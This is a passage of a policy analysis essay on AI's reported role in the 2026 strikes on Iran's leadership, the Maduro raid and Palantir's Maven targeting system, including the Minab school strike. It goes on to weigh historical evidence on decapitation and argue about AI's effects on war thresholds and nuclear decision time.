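Later accounts often make stronger claims about AI's role than the original reports. NDTV's *Israel Is Using 'New, Classified' AI To Target Iran's Top Leaders* cites the Post and places the platform "at the heart" of the operation, but the officials quoted in the Post described it as one of several advantages. Trump credited American intelligence and "Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems", a phrase too vague to show whether AI was involved. No official quoted in the original reports said that AI chose to kill Khamenei or ran the operation.

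### The campaign after 28 February and the failure in Qom

Israel kept targeting Iran's leaders after the first day, and within about a month its military claimed to have killed more than 250 other senior officials. Israel has not published a list of the strikes that missed, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

Some misses are publicly known. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who later succeeded him, was at the compound on 28 February and survived with serious injuries, partly because he had gone into a garden. Iran's top intelligence officer also escaped that day's strikes.

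In early March Israel bombed the Qom headquarters of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. Dozens of members were expected there to discuss the succession. The bombs destroyed the building but did not harm the members or prevent their meeting, which they had held online. An Israeli defence official said afterwards that the strike was meant to stop the assembly from meeting, not to kill anyone.

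It is unclear from the reports whether AI predicted the gathering in Qom. Either way, the case illustrates Goldfarb and Lindsay's point that an intelligent enemy changes the problem. Before 28 February, Iranian leaders met in person almost every week. The successful strike on Khamenei gave them a strong reason to stop, which made the old pattern less useful for predicting what they would do next.

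### The capture of Maduro

American special operations forces seized Maduro and his wife in Caracas and took them to the United States to face drug charges. Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid, which included bombing across the capital, killed 83 people, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

On 13 February The Wall Street Journal reported that the American military had used Anthropic's Claude in the Maduro raid. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the military had access through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) reported the same day, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not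 confirm what Claude had done. Anthropic declined to discuss any specific operation, and the episode contributed to a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's terms of use.

There is reasonable evidence that Claude was involved, since two news organisations reported it from their own sources, although those sources may overlap. The evidence about its role is much weaker. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, but it could also have used Claude to summarise documents, and the Guardian found it unclear which of Claude's abilities the military had used. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's article, mentions AI-enabled targeting that helped with the bombing in Caracas. Reuters' summary of the same article does not. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't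 establish that Claude did the targeting, let alone that it found Maduro.

### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the American software mentioned most often in reports on the Iran war. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested.

Maven gathers information that used to be in separate systems and shows it on one map. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and people are supposed to check the labels. The software can then propose and rank the available aircraft or other weapons, using factors such as distance and fuel. A user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's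 chief digital and AI officer, said this had previously taken eight or nine systems (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but the exercises measured output, so they cannot establish that rigour was preserved. The CSIS analysis also relies partly on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations.

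American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that work that used to take hours or days took seconds with AI tools, and that people still made the final decision on what to strike. AI also saved time on tasks other than choosing targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force general who said that AI cut the time to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

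Accounts of Claude's role in Maven differ. The Washington Post, partly reproduced in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), cited three people familiar with the system who said that Maven, with Claude built into it, was helping to identify and prioritise targets in real time. The Decoder, drawing on the same Post reporting, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets with their coordinates. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on to a system that largely predates language models. It says Claude mainly helps Maven's other parts work together and makes the software easier to use, and does not recommend targets directly. Both accounts can be right, because Maven could recommend targets even if Claude does not.

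O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts Khamenei among the targets that American and Israeli forces struck with Maven's help, but names no source. The Post, the Financial Times and CNN describe Israeli jets, Israeli surveillance and help from American intelligence. A senior American official told Axios that US strikes were aimed at Iran's missile programme (*Israel targets Khamenei, top leaders in bid to bring down Iran's regime*, 2026). Maven may have supported the wider operation that day, but there is no good public evidence that it located Khamenei.

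Maven also does not show whether hitting more targets will win the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In July, Cooper reportedly warned Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. UN investigators later found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late November, so most of what follows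 comes from officials who described it anonymously.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed the record into Maven with other possible targets, and the school became one of the targets recommended for the first day.

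Several people could have caught the mistake later. But the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work that had once taken hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Some personnel also expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why, and Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

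This looks like automation bias, specifically an error of omission. Unlike in the usual example, the software was apparently not designed to give the warning, so the staff were relying on a check that did not exist.

In March officials had told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. The later account cites both, but the two accounts can be reconciled. People failed to update the record, and a faster process then gave their colleagues less chance to notice. More time might not have helped anyone who looked only at the database, but a recent satellite image would have raised obvious doubts. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not show that AI independently decided to attack a school.

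After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work said the feature has already found some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

Khamenei's location was recent information about one man, and under Israeli doctrine two senior officers were supposed to confirm it. The record on Minab was about a decade out of date and was one of more than a thousand that American staff had to process for a single day. The two cases involve different militaries, but they suggest that the checks on the most carefully checked target are weak evidence of how well people check the rest.

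### Did AI advise anyone to go to war?

The war plan already included the attack on Khamenei when new intelligence showed that his meeting had moved. That intelligence changed the timing of the attack by less than a day, but not the two countries' reasons for attacking, which concerned Iran's nuclear programme, missiles and regime. More than half a dozen current and former Israeli intelligence officials told the Financial Times that killing Khamenei was a political decision and not simply a technological achievement.

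None of the reports on Iran or Venezuela shows AI advising a government on whether to go to war. They show AI helping to find people, select targets and speed up strikes, which are mostly decisions about how to fight. Before the war, Assaad and Williams also knew only of AI influencing decisions to go to war indirectly, through intelligence. Governments could still have used AI for these decisions without disclosing it. For example, before the attack, the CIA concluded that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard might replace Khamenei, the kind of judgement that should inform a decision to go to war. Reuters' sources did not mention AI in connection with this assessment, but the CIA could have used a tool such as Osiris without saying so.

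Confirmation of the meeting may also have affected whether Trump attacked, as well as when. American sources told Reuters that it set the whole operation in motion. Officials also believed that Iran's leaders would go into hiding once a war began, so waiting could have meant losing the chance to kill them. If Khamenei had gone to a bunker that week, Trump might have attacked anyway, or might have let the next round of negotiations go ahead. The public record is not enough to settle this. Historians would need to know whether Trump had already committed to the war by then, and whether the plan would have gone ahead without the strike on Khamenei.

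## Does removing a leader work, and does AI make such wars more likely?

The strike on Khamenei succeeded as an operation, but governments remove leaders for a political purpose, such as ending a war quickly or bringing down a regime. Whether they achieve that purpose depends mostly on what the survivors do. Knowing which building a leader will be in does little to help a government predict how the survivors will act.

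### How removing a leader is supposed to work

The most modest aim is paralysis. An army whose commanders are dead or cut off may not know where to move or whether to fire, even if the regime survives. A second aim is coercion. A successor who fears being killed next may accept terms that the previous leader refused.

Regime collapse is the most ambitious aim. John Warden, an American air power theorist, argued that decapitation can trigger it, according to Stoil (2026), writing for the US Army War College. A former senior American intelligence officer describes the reasoning in the Miami Herald, writing that once enough leaders are gone, the structure below them either breaks apart or becomes weak enough for a popular uprising to finish it. Netanyahu gave this reason in March 2026, when he said Israel was undermining Iran's regime to give Iranians "an opportunity to remove it" (Collinson,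 *How Israel killing leaders in Iran could complicate Trump’s search*).

Critics reply that someone usually takes the leader's place. Stoil argues that killing leaders will not bring down Iran's regime unless the attackers also dismantle the "arms and fingers" of repression. The successor may also be more hostile, according to Robert Pape, a political scientist who has studied air power since the 1990s. Three days after the strike on Khamenei, he argued that a foreign attack turns the dead leader into a martyr, so successors have to prove their resolve and moderation looks like disloyalty (Pape 2026).

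Killing a country's leaders can also eliminate people who could have made peace. In March Israel killed Ali Larijani, by then Iran's de facto leader, whom some American scholars considered a pragmatist. Trump said the first attack had killed most of the people Washington had considered as possible new leaders.

These objections seem to conflict, because losing one pragmatist shouldn't matter much if institutions make every leader replaceable. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile them by separating a regime's survival from its policy. After Pericles died of plague in 429 BC, Athens remained a democracy but abandoned his cautious strategy against Sparta. The Soviet regime survived Stalin's death in 1953, and within three years Khrushchev had denounced Stalin and reversed major policies. A leader's death may therefore change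 a state's policy without ending the regime, and the new policy may be better or worse for the attacker.

The same essay lists three conditions that make collapse more likely: the leader holds the system together personally, the elite is losing its commitment to the regime, and there is no tested way to choose a successor. Military pressure and someone ready to exploit the confusion also help. Its only clear example is Nazi Germany, where resistance collapsed almost immediately after Hitler killed himself. But Soviet troops were already in Berlin, so even this case is weak evidence that the leader's death was decisive.

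### Assassination attempts on national leaders

The effect of killing a leader is hard to measure because assassins tend to strike in troubled countries, where a change of regime or a war may be coming anyway. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) therefore compares attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. If chance separates the two groups, later differences between them are probably due to the leader's death.

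The two economists collected data on 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt on one failed. Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect. Killing a leader tended to intensify small conflicts, and there was weaker evidence that it hastened the end of large ones.

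This is the best statistical evidence that removing a national leader can change a country's institutions, but it gives only limited support for decapitation. The 13 points are the difference between successful and failed attempts. Only about one in five attempts in this data succeeded, so a plotter with average odds could expect a gain of about 2.6 points, even if failure did no harm. Most of the attackers were also people with guns or bombs, not foreign air forces, and a foreign attack may rally people behind a regime in a way that a lone gunman does not.

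### Air strikes and the hunt for Saddam Hussein

Evidence on strikes by foreign air forces is less encouraging. *Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) examined more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing succeeds when it defeats the enemy's military strategy, not when it targets leaders, civilians or the economy. *The True Worth of Air Power* (Pape, 2004) counted six American attempts at decapitation in 16 years, all of which failed or backfired. In 1986 American aircraft missed Muammar Gaddafi but killed his young daughter, and Pape thinks this probably led to the bombing of Pan Am flight 103. In 1999 the United States planned three days of strikes in and near Belgrade to make Slobodan Milošević change his policy in Kosovo. Serbian forces responded by killing thousands of Kosovars and expelling almost a million.

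The strikes in these six cases failed to kill the top leader, so they are better evidence of how hard leaders were to hit than of what would have happened if one had died. One of the targets was Saddam Hussein. On the evening of 19 March 2003, President Bush approved a strike on Dora Farms, a compound near Baghdad, because informants had told the CIA that Saddam was there. The report brought forward the start of a war that the government had already planned, as a report of a leader's location also did in Iran 23 years later. Two stealth aircraft dropped bunker-busting bombs, and ships fired about 40 cruise missiles. Saddam was not there, and American troops who later searched the site found no bunker.

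Human Rights Watch later counted 50 American strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion and found that none had killed its intended target. Many relied on satellite phone positions that were accurate only to within about 100 metres. In a city, a circle of that size can contain dozens of homes. A system that could combine the phone signal with cameras, messages and guards' routines might have done much better.

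Better information might not have produced a better war. Ground troops brought down the regime within weeks and captured Saddam in December, but an insurgency followed that took the United States years to escape. Pape credits the early raids with helping the troops by raising confidence that the regime would soon fall. He concludes that, in general, air power wins wars by working with ground forces, which make enemy troops gather where aircraft can hit them.

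Pape uses the killing of the Chechen separatist leader Dzhokhar Dudayev in April 1996 to show that a perfect strike can also fail. Dudayev had been too careful for Russia to find, but he agreed to a call with the king of Morocco, who was acting as a mediator, and Russian aircraft homed in on his satellite phone. According to Pape, his death strengthened the resistance, gave power to commanders who were less willing to negotiate, and led to years of war. Pape leaves out that the two sides signed a ceasefire in August 1996 that led to Russia's withdrawal, and that the Chechen who signed it, Aslan Maskhadov, was a relative moderate whom voters elected president in 1997. The second war began in 1999. Killing Dudayev did not defeat the Chechens, but the case is much weaker evidence that his death prevented peace.

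### Why evidence on armed groups may not apply to states

States kill the leaders of armed groups far more often than the leaders of other states, so researchers have more data on those killings. Jenna Jordan, a scholar of international relations, studied nearly 300 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which states killed or captured leaders of terrorist groups. The groups rarely collapsed afterwards, and Jordan called the practice "a misguided strategy".

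Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, objects that most earlier studies looked only at successful operations and counted anything short of a quick, decisive defeat as a failure. Like Jones and Olken, Johnston compared successful attempts with failed ones, using 118 attempts on insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns. The usual predictors of victory over insurgents mostly did not predict which attempts would succeed, which suggests that chance played a large part. After a successful attempt, the war was more likely to end, the government was more likely to win, and violence and insurgent attacks decreased. But Johnston says that decapitation is "not a silver bullet" and works better as part of a wider campaign.

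In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price (2012) studied 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that had not. The effect was half as large for groups about ten years old and disappeared by about age twenty. This helps explain why the studies disagree, since researchers who look mainly at old groups will find that removing a leader rarely works.

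Price's explanation for the effect is a reason not to apply it to states. According to the Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, a summary of Price's research, terrorist groups are violent, clandestine and based on shared values, which makes their leaders unusually influential and hard to replace. A group in hiding can't easily meet publicly to choose a successor, and its leader may be the only person who knows all its contacts. A state has ministries, tax revenue, an army and usually a written procedure for replacing its leader. Even if Price's results did apply to states, they would predict little or no effect in Iran, because the Islamic Republic was 47 years old when Khamenei died.

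The political setting also differs, because a government hunting an insurgent leader is already at war with the group, while a strike on a foreign head of state may start a war. Johnston doubts that martyrdom matters much for insurgents, partly because followers who betray their leader evidently don't revere him. Israel also had informants inside Iran's regime, but an official who betrays a leader may still object to a foreign air force bombing the capital. Betrayal is therefore weak evidence of how the rest of the state will respond.

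### Iran nine months later

The American and Israeli governments had no single agreed aim in Iran. *Striking the Top Without Invading* (Alrababah and Di Lonardo) reports that Trump first spoke of regime change, while his secretaries of defence and state later stressed reducing Iran's military capabilities. *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (Rajan, 2026) finds that the administration's aims shifted between nuclear sites, ballistic missiles and "liberating" Iranians. Israel wanted to remove the threat from Iran's missiles and allied militias, stop it from getting a nuclear weapon and weaken the regime enough for others to topple it.

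The regime has not fallen. Within three weeks of the strike, *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime* (Vatanka, 2026) described how it had quickly made Khamenei's son Mojtaba supreme leader and how the Revolutionary Guard had gained power. Iran had prepared for this. Khamenei was 86, and officials had been planning a transition since the war of June 2025, according to IEP@BU's *Decapitation Without Collapse*. They had also spread authority among many bodies, including 31 provincial commands of the Revolutionary Guard that can operate alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that more militant subordinates often replaced the other officials Israel killed, and that no mass protests had followed by late March. Trump argued that regime change had happened anyway because the leaders were "all very different". By that standard, any successful killing counts as regime change, even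 if the same institutions stay in power and pursue the same policies.

The new leadership accepted some deals. In April Mojtaba Khamenei, who communicated mainly through messengers carrying notes, approved a two-week ceasefire, according to Hindustan Times' *Away from public eye, how an 'injured' Mojtaba influenced truce deal*. He also hesitated before backing a preliminary agreement with the United States. The president had threatened to resign if Khamenei rejected it, and the central bank governor had warned that food and medical supplies could run out by the end of August. Iran's security council approved the agreement by 12 votes to 1, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *Report Says Khamenei’s Absence Fuels Questions Over Leadership Stability*. This is evidence against the claim that decapitation left nobody able to make peace. It also suggests that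 the American naval blockade persuaded Iran's leaders more than fear of assassination did.

Neither agreement brought a lasting peace. Raufoglu reported in *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz* that the United States began new strikes on 12 July, after Iran declared the strait closed and attacked a commercial ship. In August the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, chose Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard in the 1980s, to run the security council. Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, sees the appointment as part of a wider rise of hardliners close to the supreme leader, who is consolidating power although he has not appeared in public since the attack.

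On 4 December Rezaei said the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, with "no exceptions". They include withdrawing American forces from around Iran, lifting sanctions and paying compensation for war damage, according to Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The American military says the shipping lanes are open, but the British navy's monitoring centre recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November, and oil prices are still more than 30% above their pre-war level. The blockade has turned back 163 vessels, and Trump says it makes a deal unnecessary. He also said on 4 December that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel has a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

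Decapitation has not produced regime change or a settlement in Iran so far. Its effect on Iran's military power is almost impossible to isolate, because the United States and Israel also hit thousands of other targets. No one can know how Khamenei would have behaved if he had survived the first day. He might have been just as unwilling to accept American terms, and at 86 he would probably have needed a successor soon.

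### Venezuela after Maduro

In Venezuela, American forces removed President Maduro but left his government in place. On the day of the raid, Trump said the United States would run the country until there could be a safe transition. Two days later, Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over on the supreme court's orders. She still governs, and her brother Jorge leads the National Assembly.

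Venezuela's policy towards Washington has changed far more than its leadership has. The interim government has signed an oil agreement with the United States, which now supports Venezuela's return to international finance. On 1 December the senior American diplomat in Caracas was in the National Assembly when Rodríguez presented an economic recovery plan, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Unveils Three-Phase Recovery Plan* (2026).

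Democracy has made less progress. The opposition leader María Corina Machado returned from exile in October and wants a presidential election in 2027, but no date has been set. Under the American plan described in The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026), Venezuela would renew its supreme court by the end of the year and then its electoral authority. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, starting a six-month period to call the election. Rodríguez has said that holding the vote before rebuilding the country would be "irresponsible", according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). On 3 December her brother promised to accept the result of any constitutional election, but he called for an end to sanctions and named no date, as The Rio Times' *Venezuela Ruling Party Vows to Accept Votes* (2026) reports. Traders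 on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of an election being scheduled by the end of June 2027 at about one in three.

The raid therefore looks like a success if the aim was to try Maduro and obtain a cooperative government, but not yet if the aim was to restore democracy. It worked as coercion because the remaining leaders chose to cooperate. They may have feared another raid or wanted relief from sanctions. Alrababah and Di Lonardo thought the same outcome was unlikely in Iran, where several institutions hold power independently of the supreme leader. A government that took Maduro's capture as proof that removing a leader generally works would have been relying on one case, less than two months old, in a country very different from Iran.

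### Does AI lower the threshold for war?

The argument that AI makes such wars more likely has four steps:

1. AI makes leaders easier to find.
2. An attack is then more likely to kill or capture them.
3. War therefore looks cheaper and shorter to the attacking government.
4. Governments start wars more often when they expect them to be cheap and short.

The first step is plausible, although the public record does not show how much AI added to Israel's other sources in Iran. The second step follows only if leaders don't adapt, and Iran's Assembly of Experts did adapt, by meeting online. AI might give attackers a large advantage for a few years, until leaders learn which habits expose them.

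There is better evidence for the third step. Collinson writes that decapitation appeals to powerful states because it promises to shorten the fighting and avoid quagmires. Alrababah and Di Lonardo see Venezuela and Iran as examples of a new American model of removing a head of state without a full-scale invasion. Ariel Levite, an expert on Israeli security at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Israel had turned assassination into a strategy when it should have been an occasional necessity. A government that has just succeeded once may find the next operation easier to approve.

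The expectation can be badly wrong even when the intelligence is excellent. Suppose that AI raises the chance of killing an enemy leader from 0.3 to 0.9, and that the killing has a 0.2 chance of bringing the political result the attacker wants. Suppose also that there is no chance of that result if the leader survives. The overall chance of success is then

P(success) = P(leader killed) × P(political result | leader killed).

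The overall chance of success rises from 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The attack is three times as likely to work, but it still fails 82% of the time. Even a system that found the leader every time could raise the overall chance only to 0.2. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, finding the leader more often cannot raise the overall chance above the second factor.

The example also shows how AI could lower the threshold for war. If the political result is worth *B* and the war costs *C*, attacking makes sense on this simple accounting only when *B* × P(success) is greater than *C*. The result must therefore be worth at least 1 ÷ P(success) times the cost:

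| How the government reasons | Chance of success it uses | How many times the cost the result must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, without AI | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| Correctly, with AI | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| With AI, treating the leader's death as success | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Even a government that reasons correctly would start more of these wars. If governments that would once have started ten now start thirty, expected successes rise from fewer than one to about five, and expected failures rise from about nine to 25. A government that confuses killing the leader with winning would go to war for almost any result worth more than the cost. Any fall in the expected cost would lead governments to go to war for even smaller gains.

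AI does much less to raise the 0.2 chance that a strike produces the intended political result. Pape wrote in 2004 that predicting which strikes will produce political results is unusually difficult. AI forecasters have also done worst on conditional questions like this one. Yet raising the 0.2 to 0.6 would triple the overall chance of success, just as raising the 0.3 to 0.9 did. Even without a reliable forecast, a government could ask whether power depends on one person, whether the elite is loyal and who would take over. The answers for Iran would have been discouraging.

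The fourth step of the argument is the hardest to test. Within two months, American forces seized one president and an American and Israeli campaign killed another country's supreme leader. Two operations under the same American president are too few to establish a trend. The technology is likely to spread. Enrique Dans, writing for CEPA, a think tank, argues that AI allows states to industrialise decapitation, and that much of what they need is commercial and increasingly accessible. If so, more governments could face the choice of whether to remove an enemy's leader, though few have an air force that can reach the enemy's capital.

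### Reasons to doubt the argument

AI could prevent some wars by making leaders fear for their own lives. Leaders usually send other people to fight, but a leader who can be found anywhere may be killed for invading a neighbour. This deters leaders only if they believe that restraint will keep them safe. Khamenei died with another round of negotiations due the following week, so other leaders may conclude that talking offers little protection. Dans expects paranoia more than deterrence, with leaders hiding and relying on fewer and fewer advisers. Collinson suggests that killings might deter lower-ranking officials from accepting the vacant posts, but Iran kept filling them.

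Decapitation may also kill far fewer people than an invasion. Venezuela's government put the death toll of the raid on Caracas at 83, while the invasion of Iraq and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000. Whether this counts in favour of AI depends on what the raid replaces, because a raid saves lives compared with an invasion but adds deaths compared with another year of sanctions and talks. Nor did a precise opening strike keep the Iran war limited, as weeks of heavy bombing followed. Alrababah and Di Lonardo warn that striking a leader without occupying the country can draw the attacker in further. They point to 1991, when President George H. W. Bush encouraged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein and then stood aside while Saddam's forces killed tens of thousands of them.

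The strongest objection to the argument is that politics explains these wars better than technology does. States tried to kill foreign leaders long before they had AI. The CIA made several attempts on Fidel Castro, and Russia found Dudayev from just a phone call. If Israeli officials are telling the truth, an agreement with Washington, rather than a lack of intelligence, kept Israel from striking Khamenei in June 2025.

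But Netanyahu had wanted to destroy the Iranian regime for much of his career, so his motive alone cannot explain why the attack came in 2026. Better tracking may explain the timing, but so may Trump's willingness to join the war and the damage Israel did to Iran in June 2025. All three came within a short period, which makes their effects hard to separate. Records of the meetings between Trump and Netanyahu could help. If the two leaders discussed the chance of killing Khamenei as a reason to expect a short war, the records would be the first good direct evidence for the threshold argument.

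## Does AI leave leaders less time to decide?

When Israeli and American officials learned that Khamenei's meeting would take place in the morning, they brought the start of a war forward by less than a day. A government under nuclear attack might have less than half an hour to respond. In both situations, AI can speed up the work that comes before a decision. Whether that gives leaders more time to think depends on what is causing the time pressure.

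### Weapons, expectations and fear

Some of the time pressure on leaders comes from weapons rather than AI. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the argument that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a government much less time to respond to an attack. The problem is often late detection more than speed. Ordinary intercontinental missiles are already hypersonic, but the newer glide vehicles fly lower, so ground radar detects them later. A slow underwater drone might give no warning. AI may help to detect such weapons.

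Faster analysis also puts pressure on leaders because people come to expect faster decisions. Admiral Cooper said that AI tools let American commanders in the Iran war make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", Arab News reports. Once staff can produce in seconds what used to take them hours, a superior who still wants hours to think may look slow, even though the consequences are no easier to weigh. Russian officials also value speed. In a 2021 speech cited in *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), President Putin said that success in military decisions depends directly on speed and accuracy.

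However, AI does not always speed up decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect it to affect the speed of decisions, leaders' perceptions and their tendency towards groupthink. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, hosted an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. Leaders in the exercise took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. A government should welcome that delay if it has time for it.

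Leaders may also hurry because they fear that the adversary will act first. Erskine and Miller describe several ways AI could increase this fear. Constant surveillance could expose mobile missile launchers, better ocean sensors could expose submarines, and cyber attacks could stop weapons from launching. Erskine and Miller do not expect AI to make a disarming strike possible in the foreseeable future, but a leader who is unsure whether the country's weapons would survive still has a reason to use them early.

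Under the earlier formula, striking first looks better once the probability of an attack exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). Suppose a government thinks that waiting through a real attack would be only four times as bad as striking on a false alarm (*r* = 4), because most of its missiles would survive. Its threshold is then 20%. If better surveillance makes its missiles easier to find and *r* rises to 9, the threshold falls to 10%. The other government can do the same calculation, so it will think an attack on itself is more likely and move closer to its own threshold, even though neither government has received any evidence that the other wants a war.

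### A nuclear warning, minute by minute

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Governments keep the details of their procedures secret, so this division of the half hour is only an illustration:

| Minutes after launch | What happens | How AI could help or hinder |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | Little effect, because the sensors have to see the launch first |
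| 2–5 | Officers check for a false alarm | Could compare sensors faster, or make a fault look convincing |
| 5–10 | Staff reach the leader and explain the attack and the options | Could prepare a summary, or add claims that staff have to check |
| 10–20 | The leader decides | Could answer questions, or steer the leader towards one option |
| 20–30 | Orders reach the crews, who launch before the enemy's missiles land | Little effect, because crews still have to verify the order |

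In this example every step except the leader's decision takes 20 minutes in total, so the leader has whatever remains of the flight time:

time to decide = flight time − 20 minutes.

Suppose AI saves two minutes on checking and two on the briefing. The leader then has 14 minutes instead of 10, which is a large improvement. But staff may spend some of the saved time questioning the software, and a missile fired from closer range may take away far more than AI can give back:

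| Flight time | Minutes to decide without AI | With AI saving 4 minutes | With AI saving 4 minutes and staff spending 3 on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | −5 | −1 | −4 |

A negative number means the government cannot launch before the enemy's missiles land, however quickly the leader decides. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less.

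These deadlines apply only to a government that wants to launch before it is hit, a policy known as launch on warning. A state with submarines that would survive the attack can wait until it knows whether there were any explosions and who caused them. Weapons that would survive an attack therefore give a leader far more time than faster software can.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation if it extended the time for decisions. The largest gains would probably come before a launch. Software that detected unusual activity at missile bases could give a government days to ask about it, while software that works during the missiles' flight can save only minutes. But an attack from submarines already on patrol might involve no visible preparations, so a government could not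 count on the extra days.

### What Petrov's delay was worth

On 26 September 1983, Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, refused to report the warning as a confirmed attack. He reasoned that if the Americans started a nuclear war, they would launch hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

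A rough calculation shows how much Petrov's reasoning was worth. Suppose that after the alarm he thought an attack and a fault equally likely. Suppose also that a report of only five missiles was 50 times as likely to come from a fault as from a real attack. The probability of an attack then falls from 50% to

1 ÷ (1 + 50) ≈ 2%.

Petrov could doubt the warning without new data, but he needed a moment to think about a feature of it that the system did not take into account. Waiting would also have brought more evidence, because ground radar detects missiles later in their flight than satellites do and would have shown none.

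It is less certain what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Arab News states that his decision prevented a mistaken nuclear strike, but Schwartz and Horowitz write only that a report could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate. Their claim is safer, because other officers might also have wondered about the five missiles or waited for the radar. But Petrov later said that if he had sent the report up the chain, "nobody would have said a word against it".

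Modern software might have recognised the sunlight, and Zatsepina cites research suggesting that AI could make threat detection more reliable. A programmer could also give a system Petrov's rule about small attacks. But developers have no data from real nuclear wars to train it on, so the next fault may be one nobody has foreseen. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in Petrov's position may trust the machine. The danger would be greater with a system that had been right for years and could write a plausible explanation of why an enemy might fire only five missiles.

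### When both sides' machines respond automatically

Automated self-defence systems respond before anyone can choose to wait, a choice that a person in Petrov's position still has. Ashley Deeks illustrates the danger with a scenario involving two states' uncrewed underwater vehicles.

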